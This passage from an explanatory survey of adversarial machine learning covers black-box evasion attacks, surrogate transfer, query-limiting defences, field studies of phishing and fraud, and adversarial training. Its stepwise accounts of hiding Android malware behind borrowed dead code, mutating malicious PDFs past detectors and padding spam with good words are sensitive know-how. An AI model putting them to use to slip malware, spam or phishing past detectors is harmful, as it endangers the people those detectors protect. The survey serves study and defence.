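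Here F is the probability that the classifier gives to the label the attacker wants, each u_i is a random direction, and σ sets the size of the test step. Directions that raise the probability count for more in the sum. The attacker chooses n, so the number of queries no longer depends directly on the number of pixels. This method, called natural evolution strategies (NES), needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than the earlier gradient-estimation attacks.

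An attacker who can't see the model can often evade it with a rough estimate of its gradient. For the earlier linear classifier with 784 weights of 0.1 or −0.1, a white-box attacker had to shift each feature by 0.064. An attacker who knows the signs of a quarter of the weights and guesses the rest at random can still evade it. The guesses mostly cancel out, so this attacker has to shift each feature by about 0.26, four times as far. *Prior Convictions* (2018) ran a similar test on 1,000 ImageNet images, with only some of the gradient's signs correct, and found that a largely wrong gradient could still cause errors.

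Attackers can further reduce the number of queries by using what they know about images. Neighbouring pixels tend to have related gradients, so a query about one also gives information about the others. *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) modelled these relations and, on handwritten digits, outperformed white-box FGSM, a weak baseline, after about 75 queries, far fewer than 1,568.

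Some score-based attacks don't use a gradient. Square Attack adds square patches to the image at random and keeps those that help. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, found that gradient estimates work better for finding the smallest change that fools a neural network, while gradient-free searches tend to work better when the size of the change is limited in advance, especially under an L∞ limit. Gradient-free searches also work on models that have no gradient, such as decision trees.

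### Attacks that see only labels

If a photograph is well inside the "dog" region, the classifier also labels every slightly altered copy "dog". Decision-based attacks, which use only labels, therefore work at the decision boundary, where a small change can alter the label.

The Boundary Attack, from Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, starts with an input that is already misclassified because the attacker has changed it enormously. It then reduces the change while keeping the wrong label. They tried it on two models from Clarifai, an image-recognition company. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made the search more efficient by estimating the direction of the gradient at the boundary:

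1. Run a line search between the misclassified input and the original until the input sits almost on the boundary.
2. Query many slightly altered copies of this boundary point, and note which ones get the wrong label.
3. Average the alterations, counting those that led to the correct label as negative. The result points roughly straight out from the boundary into the misclassified region.
4. Step in that direction, and start again from the new point.

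The line search in the next round usually ends closer to the original. The second step uses most of the queries, so later attacks try fewer directions. *QEBA* takes gradients from models the attacker can inspect and searches only along the directions in which those gradients vary most. One attack compared in *Back in Black* (2021) uses an image-generating model to narrow the search.

Ilyas and colleagues used labels in another way, to estimate the missing score. Their attacker adds random noise to an image many times and counts how often the wanted label comes up. The more often it does, the further the image is inside the region with that label, so the count can be used in place of the score. This takes many queries to get one number, while a score-based attacker needs only one.

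They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for at most ten classes. The target class usually wasn't among them for an unrelated photograph, so the attacker started with a photograph of the target class and gradually blended in the unrelated one while keeping the target class on the list.

### Surrogates and transfer

An attacker with a surrogate model can compute its gradient directly and run any white-box attack on it. The difficulty is training a surrogate that resembles the target closely enough for those attacks to work on the target too.

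Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a surrogate neural network on labels from the target. They started with a small set of images, such as ten examples of each digit, had the target label them and trained the surrogate on the results. Then they added a copy of each image, shifted slightly in the direction that changed the surrogate's output fastest, had the target label the copies and trained again. This concentrated the queries where labels were most useful for learning the boundary. Querying random noise didn't work, probably because noise looks nothing like digits. The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

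They tested the attack on MetaMind, a company that trained and hosted models for its users. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits and got back a model that they could query but not inspect, which labelled 94.97% of digits correctly. Their results show that a surrogate can be a poor classifier and still be useful for an attack. The surrogate they started from 150 other digits labelled only 81.20% correctly, but MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the digits that they altered using FGSM on the surrogate. When they started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate's accuracy fell to 67.00%, but MetaMind's model still misclassified 78.72% of the altered digits.

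These figures make the attack look somewhat more effective than it is, because each pixel could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be obvious in most photographs. With the same limit on changes to images of road signs, between 64% and 69% of the altered images transferred.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, identified three factors that determine whether an attack transfers. Two of them appear in an approximation of how much an L2 change of size ε, calculated on the surrogate, raises the target's loss:

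$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2\,\cos\theta$$

The norm ‖∇ₓℓ‖₂ measures how sensitive the target is to its inputs, and θ is the angle between the target's gradient and the surrogate's. If the two models are identical, cos θ is 1 and the attacker does as well as in a white-box attack. In the linear example with 784 features, a white-box attacker needed an L2 change of 1.79. An attacker with a surrogate for which cos θ is 0.5 would need a change of 3.57.

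The third factor is how much the surrogate's loss would vary if the attacker trained it on a different sample of the same kind of data. If it varies a lot, an input optimized against the surrogate may only exploit a quirk of that surrogate. Demontis and colleagues therefore recommend simple surrogates, which vary less. They also sought inputs that the surrogate misclassifies with the highest confidence within the allowed perturbation, because these transfer better than inputs that barely cross its boundary.

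They tested this on images of 8s and 9s without sending the target any queries. The target and the surrogate learned from separate sets of 5,900 images. Simpler surrogates transferred better on average, and they did about as well when trained on only a fifth of the images. The main findings also held for detectors of malicious Android apps, where the attacker could add features but not remove them. For poisoning, the best surrogates were usually about as complex as the target, so a poisoner needs to know more about the target than an evader does to choose a good surrogate.

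The surrogate can be a different type of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regression could both serve as surrogates for every type studied except decision trees. Transfer is less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong label, because two models may give the same altered picture different wrong labels.

### How the routes compare

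The less the classifier reveals, the more queries an attacker needs. Ilyas and colleagues measured this on a single ImageNet classifier, with pixel changes of up to 0.05 and a randomly chosen target label. The table sets their results beside those of Papernot and colleagues, who also attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google:

| Attack | Feedback | Goal | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
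| Ilyas and colleagues | Scores for all classes | Chosen label, photographs | 11,550 per image | 99.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | Chosen label, photographs | 49,624 per image | 93.6% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label | Chosen label, photographs | 2.7 million per image | 90% |
| Papernot and colleagues, Amazon | Top label | Any wrong label, digits | 800 in total | 96.19% |
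| Papernot and colleagues, Google | Top label | Any wrong label, digits | 800 in total | 88.94% |

The per-image figures are medians. The surrogate attack appears to need far fewer queries partly because its task was easier. It altered digits instead of photographs, was allowed changes six times as large, and could produce any wrong label. But it also has a real advantage, because the attacker queries the target only to build the surrogate. After those 800 queries, Papernot and colleagues altered 10,000 digits without querying the target again, whereas a query-based attacker has to start again with each new image.

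Attacks now need fewer queries, but those that see the model's scores still need fewer than those that see only its labels. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that strong score-based attacks can find an adversarial example with dozens of queries, while decision-based attacks need thousands. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports that decision-based attacks can need up to tens of thousands. Part of the drop from the 2018 figures probably reflects easier goals, since any wrong label is easier to get than a chosen one.

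Current success rates for transfer are harder to summarise because different papers often use different tests. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) found that the field had no standard benchmark for transfer attacks, and set out to build one. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) lists several techniques that raise success rates, including varying the input during the attack and using several surrogates at once.

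Results can also depend heavily on the set-up. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) tested attacks inside a diffusion model, which generates an image in many small steps. Across 100 images, a transfer attack fooled the target 29% of the time, and a score-based attack using NES only 10%, because each step pulled the image back towards its original class. A method that used the same number of queries per step to steer the generator itself succeeded 49% of the time.

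### Limiting queries, spotting them and blurring the replies

The simplest defence is to charge for queries or cap them. In 2018, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, 11,550 queries would have cost about $22, and 2.7 million about $6,500. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) therefore counts a score-based attack as failed if it reaches a fixed number of queries without success.

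Attackers can respond by getting more out of each query. After the first few rounds, Papernot and colleagues extended only a random selection of their query set, so it no longer doubled each round. This reduced the number of queries for ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600. On the Google model, with a logistic regression surrogate, a version of this method reached a misclassification rate of 97.72% with 2,000 queries, compared with 92.05% for the original method with 6,400. They also point out that colluding users can get around a per-account cap by splitting the queries between them.

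A defender can also look for suspicious sequences of queries. Each query in an attack may be harmless on its own, but a line search or gradient estimate requires many nearly identical inputs, which ordinary users rarely send. Stateful detection compares each new query with a record of past ones. *Blacklight* (2020), an early defence against query-based attacks, covered five attacks, including both score-based and decision-based ones. Decision-based attacks should be the easiest to detect because they send the most near-duplicates.

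Attackers can make their queries harder to detect by sending inputs that don't resemble each other. *You Only Query Once* (2021) uses at most two queries per image to search for a universal perturbation, a single change that causes errors on many different images. It estimates the gradient by combining replies about a whole batch of images, so a defender who watches for repeated queries about the same image sees very few, though the total across all images can still be large. An attacker who trains a surrogate on independently collected data sends no queries for the defender to detect until they use the finished input.

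The third option is to make the replies less informative. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies the classifier's raw scores by a random factor, which leaves their order, and so the label, unchanged. If the toy spam filter multiplied each score by a random number between 0.5 and 2, "cheap pills", which has a true score of 4.26, could get any score from 2.13 to 8.52, and "cheap pills meeting", at 1.64, could get any from 0.82 to 3.28. These ranges overlap, so a spammer could no longer be sure from one reply to each message that adding "meeting" lowered the true score.

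But the spammer can send each message 20 times and average the replies. The filter could prevent this by always using the same factor for the same message, but the spammer could then add a different meaningless word to each copy, since words the filter has never seen have a weight of zero. *Dashed Line Defense* is designed for attackers who adapt to the defence. Label-only attackers can ignore the scaling. Randomising the labels would hinder them but also cause mistakes on legitimate mail. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a theoretical analysis of this trade-off, in which the defender's best policy was usually either to randomise uniformly, regardless of accuracy, or not to randomise at all.

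### What secrecy is worth

Hiding the model slows the attacker down. At ten queries a second, 11,550 queries take 19 minutes and 2.7 million take just over three days. A spammer who can send 1,000 test emails a day would need 25 days for the 25,000 queries in Lowd and Meek's experiment. If the filter's owner retrains it every week, the first week's replies come from an outdated version. Lowd and Meek left open how much of what the attacker had learned would still be useful after retraining.

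Secrecy can't rule out evasion, however, because the classifier gets the same inputs wrong whether or not anyone can see its weights. The defender can't withhold every reply either, since a spammer with an account behind the filter can always see whether a message arrived and so learn how the filter labeled it. Even an attacker who gets no replies can train a surrogate on similar data, as Demontis and colleagues did.

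Papernot and colleagues tested a defense that hides a network's weakness and one that tries to remove it. The first, defensive distillation, flattens the gradient, so FGSM failed when they applied it directly to the protected networks. It succeeded when they used a surrogate, whose gradient was intact. They then gave another network adversarial training with pixel changes of 0.3. Attacks of the same size through a surrogate succeeded on only 1.31% of digits, but increasing the change to 0.4 raised the success rate to 10.30%.

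## What does it take to evade a classifier in use?

To evade a classifier in use, an attacker has to find feature values that it mislabels and produce a real email, program or road sign that has those values and still works as intended.

### From features back to real objects

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains the real objects, from the feature space, which contains the numbers the classifier computes from them. A feature mapping, φ, turns an object z into its features, x = φ(z). The attacker needs to go from features back to an object. This is fairly easy for digital images, because the attacker can set each pixel independently. It is hard for programs, because the mapping usually can't be inverted or differentiated, and many combinations of features don't correspond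 to any working program.

In the toy spam filter, deleting "pills" from "cheap pills" lowers the score by 2.61, exactly as much as adding "meeting" does. The filter's arithmetic treats the two changes alike, but the first leaves an advertisement that doesn't mention its product. Pierazzi and colleagues sort such practical limits into four constraints, which for a spammer might look like this:

| Constraint | What the attacker needs | Example |
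|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | A change the attacker is able to make | The spammer can edit the text, but not the headers that the recipient's server adds |
| Preserved semantics | An object that still serves its purpose | The message still tells readers what to buy and where |
| Plausibility | An object that looks genuine to a person | "Meeting" and "agenda" appear in a sensible sentence |
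| Robustness to preprocessing | A change that survives any cleaning before classification | Words in white text on a white background fail if the filter discards invisible text |

No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues treat a modified program's semantics as preserved if both it and the original pass a set of automated tests. People usually have to judge plausibility.

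Meeting these constraints tends to change features that the attacker had no wish to change. If T is the series of changes the attacker makes to the object, then

$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta^{*} + \eta$$

where δ* is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effect. Suppose the spammer works the two good words into a sentence, "Meeting agenda: cheap pills on offer". If "offer" has a weight of 1 and "on" has a weight of zero, the score rises from −0.84 to 0.16 and the filter blocks the message. Side effects can also help the attacker, but it is rarely possible to calculate them in advance. An attacker who aims well past the decision boundary has some room for bad luck.

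Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real object that evades the classifier can exist only if some permitted change in the feature space evades it. Such a change doesn't always mean that a real evading object exists, but it does if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change through some valid change to the object, as with the pixels of a digital image.

### Android malware with borrowed code

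To test whether these constraints protect a classifier, Pierazzi and colleagues attacked two detectors of malicious Android apps. DREBIN is a linear SVM whose features record which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains. Sec-SVM is a hardened version that spreads the weight over more features, so an attacker has to change more of them. The attacker had full knowledge of both detectors.

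The attack disguises malware with code from harmless apps:

1. Find the features that most strongly suggest a harmless app, and cut out pieces of real apps that contain them, along with any other code those pieces need.
2. Insert each piece into a minimal app to measure its side effects.
3. Choose the pieces that most improve the malware's score, skipping any that add a dangerous permission or more than one new permission.
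4. Insert them behind a condition that is always false, but that program analysis has difficulty recognising as false.

The borrowed code never runs, so the malware behaves as before. Pierazzi and colleagues used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malicious, and trained the detectors on two thirds of them. From the remaining third, they took the malware that each detector had caught and tried to disguise it. Every app that their tool managed to modify evaded the detector, whether they aimed just past the decision boundary or well beyond it. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

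The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-transplanting software crashed, so an attacker using the same tool would fail on some apps. Pierazzi and colleagues checked only that the modified apps installed and started, and did not test every function. Both detectors examine an app's code without running it, and one that monitored the app as it ran would not detect the borrowed code.

Sec-SVM's hardening did little to stop this attack. It forced the attacker to add more features, but one piece of borrowed code brings many features at once, and the disguised apps still resembled ordinary ones in size and other statistics. The hardening also reduced detection of undisguised malware, from 90% of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set for DREBIN to 69% for Sec-SVM.

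### Good words in spam

A spammer has an easier job than a malware author, because adding a few words rarely stops an email from working as an advertisement. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek looked for lists of words that a spammer could add to any message. They attacked the same two kinds of Hotmail filter as in their reverse-engineering experiments, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, and measured how many added words were needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

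An attacker who can't query the filter has to guess which words will make spam look legitimate. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them. Words far more common in ordinary English than in spam worked much better. An attacker with an account behind the filter can do better still by writing a message that the filter only just blocks, then adding one dictionary word at a time. Any word that gets the message delivered is a good word. A longer version of the search ranks the good words and keeps the best.

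| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words far more frequent in English than in spam | 112 | 149 | None |
| First good words found | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Best good words found | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

The first row makes guessing look more effective than it is, because an attacker without feedback couldn't know which source of words to choose. The 112 words came from a collection of news articles and the 149 from Usenet, and each source was the worst or nearly the worst of the four tested against the other filter.

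The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter on ordinary mail, but it was easier to evade with queries. It gave a few words very large negative weights, so an attacker who found those words could disguise spam by adding only a few of them.

Lowd and Meek also tried retraining the filters. Before retraining, adding up to 100 words from a list of 1,000 cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% for naive Bayes and by almost 100% for maximum entropy, even with the less thorough search. After retraining on newer mail that included disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. The simulated spammer did not then look for new words, so the experiment does not test how well retrained filters hold up against a spammer who adapts to them.

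### Evolving malicious PDFs

The 2013 attack on PDF detectors altered counts of keywords without producing a working file. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) produced working files, assuming an attacker who could see the detector's score but not its internals. The program starts with 48 variants of a malicious PDF and randomly deletes, inserts or replaces parts of each, taking new parts from three harmless PDFs. It opens every variant in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with a PDF reader, and checks whether the file still tries to contact the same internet addresses. The program replaces variants that no longer do this, then mutates the most promising files again, for up to 20 generations.

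Xu and colleagues tried this on 500 malicious files and two detectors, Hidost and a re-implementation of PDFrate. For each detector, they found a version of every file that evaded detection and still worked. On one desktop computer, this took an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 for Hidost. Hidost's designers had built it to resist evasion, and had reported that the strongest disguise they could think of raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

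Both detectors had learned accidental features of their training data. In one case, inserting ordinary pages into a malicious file lowered its PDFrate score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5. The most influential change was the increase in the number of fonts from 0 to 70. Malware authors rarely include any text, so PDFrate had learned to treat a file without fonts as suspicious. It also counted how often the JavaScript keyword appeared, but the PDF reader would run a malicious script even without the keyword.

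Of the 2,859 files that evaded Hidost, 2,077 had both gained and lost features, though earlier researchers often assumed that an attacker could only add to a PDF. The sandbox let the program try risky deletions and throw away the failures.

The 500 files were a small part of a collection of 10,980, mainly because most of the malware did not show its network activity in the sandbox. Xu and colleagues argue that a malware author, who knows what the program is meant to do, could easily build a better test. The larger limitation is that the attacker needs a score for every variant and a defender who doesn't react. Both conditions are realistic if the attacker has a private copy of the detector. A copy of a different detector may be enough. For 388 of the 500 files, the versions that evaded Hidost also evaded PDFrate, though the versions that evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two files.

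### Signs and glasses in front of a camera

An attacker who prints an object also has to allow for the camera. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an earlier attack on face recognition that used printed eyeglass frames. Its designers had to choose colours that a printer could reproduce, make the pattern work when the wearer's head turned, and keep colour changes smooth so the frames would look like ordinary glasses. The attack's success still depended on the lighting and the distance from the camera.

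Road signs are harder still to attack, because a moving car's camera captures them from many distances. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving, although the attackers had no access to its model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on a wider range of commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded 100% of the time against a particular function of a particular system but were unreliable against others, and the overall success rate was much lower than academic results had suggested.

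One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign in memory once they have recognised it. To hide a stop sign from such a system, the attacker has to succeed in every frame as the car approaches. If an attack works on 95% of frames and the camera captures 40 independent frames, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. Successive frames look alike, so the true chance would probably be higher. The same memory could help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because a single success might be enough.

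### What real attackers do

These experiments show what attackers could do, but there is less evidence about what they actually do. Much of it concerns phishing, in which a fake website imitates a real company's to steal passwords. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages.

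In July 2022, the company's detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages and left them to human analysts. Most were unlike anything in the training data. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* includes screenshots of 100 pages that the researchers judged evasive, and the tricks they found had been around for decades. Vassilev and colleagues cite the study as a real-world case of evasion, but they put the number of uncertain pages at 4,600 and list the tricks as cropping, masking and blurring images.

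This is good evidence that crude methods can cause problems for a modern detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones, because the sample contains only pages the detector classified with low confidence. A well-optimised attack would have caused the detector to classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so no analyst would have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded only that they could not yet prove that real attackers compute gradients.

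They also argue that researchers use the wrong measures of what an attack requires. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team submitted its solution first, and the winners submitted theirs last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker short of time might well prefer the third-placed team's method. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

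A real attacker usually faces more than one classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence as having several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which message or feature caused it.

Later field studies mostly support this picture. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 451,514 phishing pages that people had reported between July 2021 and July 2023 and ran them through detectors that look for imitations of known brands. With an updated list of logos, the detector Phishpedia caught 88% of the pages that imitated brands on its list, but only 70% of all the pages. Another detector, PhishIntention,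 raised no false alarms on a set of harmless pages but caught only 53% of the phishing pages.

Among the pages that got through, Ji and colleagues found some with no logo, some with no login form, and one with "facebook" written in capitals in a different font. The miss rates also include cases where the phisher may not have tried to evade the detector, such as when a company had redesigned its logo or was never on the list. The collection leaves out any page so convincing that nobody reported it.

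A phishing page has to deceive a person as well as a detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues) studied how users perceive altered pages, and Ji and colleagues cite user studies in which such pages remained a threat to people. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) found that realistic, easily made changes reduced detectors' performance by 3 to 10%, and that some detectors were immune to the most realistic changes.

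Outside phishing, the gap between published attacks and working systems also seems large. Wu (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, attacked commercial image-recognition services. Papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks were less effective on these services, which Wu attributes to common mistakes in how researchers test attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detectors, where outsiders can't see the model's gradients or easily query it, and attackers can't change features freely because the features depend on one another. It considers simple changes made without knowledge of the model more practical. Its claim that no real intruder has used gradients relies on Apruzzese and colleagues, so it adds no new evidence for that claim.

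The lack of gradients doesn't make a classifier safe. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes and keep the best, which is roughly what Xu and colleagues' program did to PDFs.

### Masks, wigs and deepfakes

Fraud against face verification is a clear case of people attacking a classifier for money. Vassilev and colleagues cite ID.me, a US company that checks selfies against identity documents. It recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool this check in the second half of 2020, as fraudsters tried to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. Some wore masks, and others used deepfakes (synthetic images or videos of a person) or showed the camera pictures of somebody else. In a later case, US prosecutors said a New Jersey man used wigs and fake driving licences in a $2.5 million fraud.

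All of these attacks are exploratory, since none interferes with training. Whether they count as evasion depends on which classifier makes the mistake. A face matcher decides whether two pictures show the same person. If a mask makes it match a fraudster to a victim's photograph, it has given an altered input the wrong label, which is evasion. If the fraudster plays a video of the victim, the matcher correctly matches the face to the victim's. The mistake is then made by the liveness check, which is supposed to detect that no live person is present.

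A fraudster can use a fake licence without evading the face matcher. If the licence carries the fraudster's own photograph beside the victim's name, the selfie and the licence show the same person, and only the document is false. The figure of 80,000 therefore mixes several kinds of attack. It also counts attempts, without showing how many succeeded.

### Do tiny changes describe a real threat?

Masks, missing logos and pages of inserted text are easy to see, but much research on images studies changes too small for people to notice. Gilmer and colleagues objected to this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They argued that anyone who studies a set of rules for the sake of security should give at least one convincing example of a system and an attacker to which those rules apply.

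The rule that a change must be invisible is hard to justify by this standard. Someone who receives a spam message has never seen the original, so the spammer has no reason to stay close to it. A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag. An attacker needs an invisible change only if a person will inspect the input and would find a visible change suspicious, and even then an input that looks innocent may be enough.

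The usual reply is that this research doesn't need a realistic attacker. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini and colleagues treat security as only one reason to study adversarial examples. Another is to use attacks to measure how badly a system can behave in the worst case, which they regard as a kind of progress separate from ordinary accuracy. For example, a self-driving car's worst-case behaviour is worth knowing even if nobody intends to make it crash.

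This is a good reason to do the research, but it limits what we can conclude about security from the results. A test that allows only small changes can underestimate an attacker who ignores that limit. Sec-SVM looked robust when researchers counted changed features, but failed against an attacker who could add as many as necessary. A test can also overestimate the danger, because a detector may be vulnerable only to combinations of features that no working program can have. Carlini and colleagues therefore want a study's purpose to determine its method, so that a test of a spam filter whose attackers can't see the model looks very different from a worst-case test of a car's vision system.

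## Why is evasion hard to prevent, and do defences against poisoning help?

Training teaches a classifier to label ordinary inputs correctly, but an attacker doesn't send ordinary inputs. A classifier can therefore have excellent test accuracy and still be easy to evade. This doesn't explain why its errors lie so close to inputs it labels correctly.

### Why accurate classifiers make nearby errors

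One explanation is that the training data leave gaps. A message containing "cheap", "pills", "meeting" and "agenda" may resemble none of the toy filter's 200 training emails, so the filter's score for it was never tested in training. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets that ordinary data almost never reach, which fits their finding that random noise did much less damage than a smaller adversarial change. This explanation fits less well with transfer, in which the same altered image often evades networks trained on separate data. Two networks that behave arbitrarily in the gaps should go wrong in different places.

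Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that neural networks are vulnerable because they are close enough to linear for many tiny changes to add up, as they do in a linear classifier. The success of their one-step attack on digits supports this. But networks are also noticeably nonlinear within the range of changes the attacker is allowed, which is why repeated steps work much better than one on ImageNet. The linear account also does not explain why training gives weight to so many faint patterns.

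Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answered that the faint patterns are useful. Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature is any function f of the input, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

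$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but fragile. Ordinary training makes no distinction between the two kinds.

A made-up example with two independent, normally distributed features shows how much this can matter. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only 0.05 and −0.05, but its standard deviation is 0.02, so it separates the classes much better. The most accurate linear classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 125. An attacker may then shift each feature by up to 0.1:

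| Classifier | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses both features | 99.6% | 2% |
| Uses only the first | 84% | 82% |

The accurate classifier has learned something true about the data, and the attacker exploits exactly that.

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a class at random, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

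The alterations might have added a little visible information about the new class, and a reply by Gabriel Goh did find a small leak of this kind. A stricter version of the experiment deals with this problem. Ilyas and colleagues relabelled every altered image of a class as the same wrong class, so that all the dogs became, say, cats. A network that learned from visible shapes would then call dogs cats in the test too and score close to zero, but the trained network scored 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, the random and fixed relabellings gave 87.9% and 64.4%.

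They also ran the experiment in the other direction, starting from a network that already resisted attacks. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same values in the robust network's last internal layer. This kept mainly the features that the robust network used. Ordinary training on the new images produced a classifier with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they used an ordinary network instead of the robust one to make the images, the resulting classifier had almost no robustness. The weakness therefore comes at least partly from the data, and any method that simply maximises accuracy will tend to produce classifiers that have it.

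This account also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data will learn similar fragile features. Among five network designs, transferred attacks most often evaded those that learned most from the relabelled images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that the features can't be mere overfitting, because they help predict the labels of new images.

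Fragile features probably aren't the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that didn't rely on such features and didn't transfer to other models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features in its internal layers than those layers can keep separate. Still, if fragile features are even one cause, collecting more ordinary data won't solve the problem, because those features would predict the label in the new data too.

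### Poisoning exploits a different weakness

Evasion relies on the finished classifier being sensitive to small changes in its input, while poisoning relies on the learning procedure being sensitive to a few of its training examples. The first weakness can exist without the second. For example, a handwritten filter with the single rule "block any message containing 'pills'" has no training to poison, but a spammer can evade it by writing "p1lls".

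Learning procedures can be sensitive for different reasons. Huang and colleagues explain that a single message can only slightly change any one word's score in SpamBayes, but it can contain thousands of words, and the filter updates each score independently. Their network traffic detector used only 54 features, one for each link in the network, but an attacker could change a few of them by a large amount. Junk traffic that raised the average load by 10% increased the share of attacks the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%.

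The type of model also affects how much damage poisoning does. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped training labels on two sets of small images. Logistic regression and a linear SVM lost clearly more accuracy than a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence against evasion is to attack the classifier during training and teach it the right answers. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as

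$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the permitted change δ that most increases the loss. The defender chooses parameters θ to keep the average loss low even after that change, which is the outer minimum. Huang and colleagues describe an early, related approach in which Dalvi and others worked out the best evasion of a spam filter and then adjusted the filter to catch it.

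For a neural network, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training approximates it in a loop:

1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Attack each one with PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues use 10 steps of 2/255 and never let a pixel move more than 8/255 from its original value.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated network.

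The attack has to be rerun each time, because the parameters have changed and the old adversarial examples may no longer be the worst ones.

For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly, because an attacker who can shift each feature by ε lowers the correct label's margin, y(w·x + b), by ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training therefore discourages any weight that lets the attacker reduce the margin by more than the weight adds to it. In the two-feature example, it would drop the second feature.

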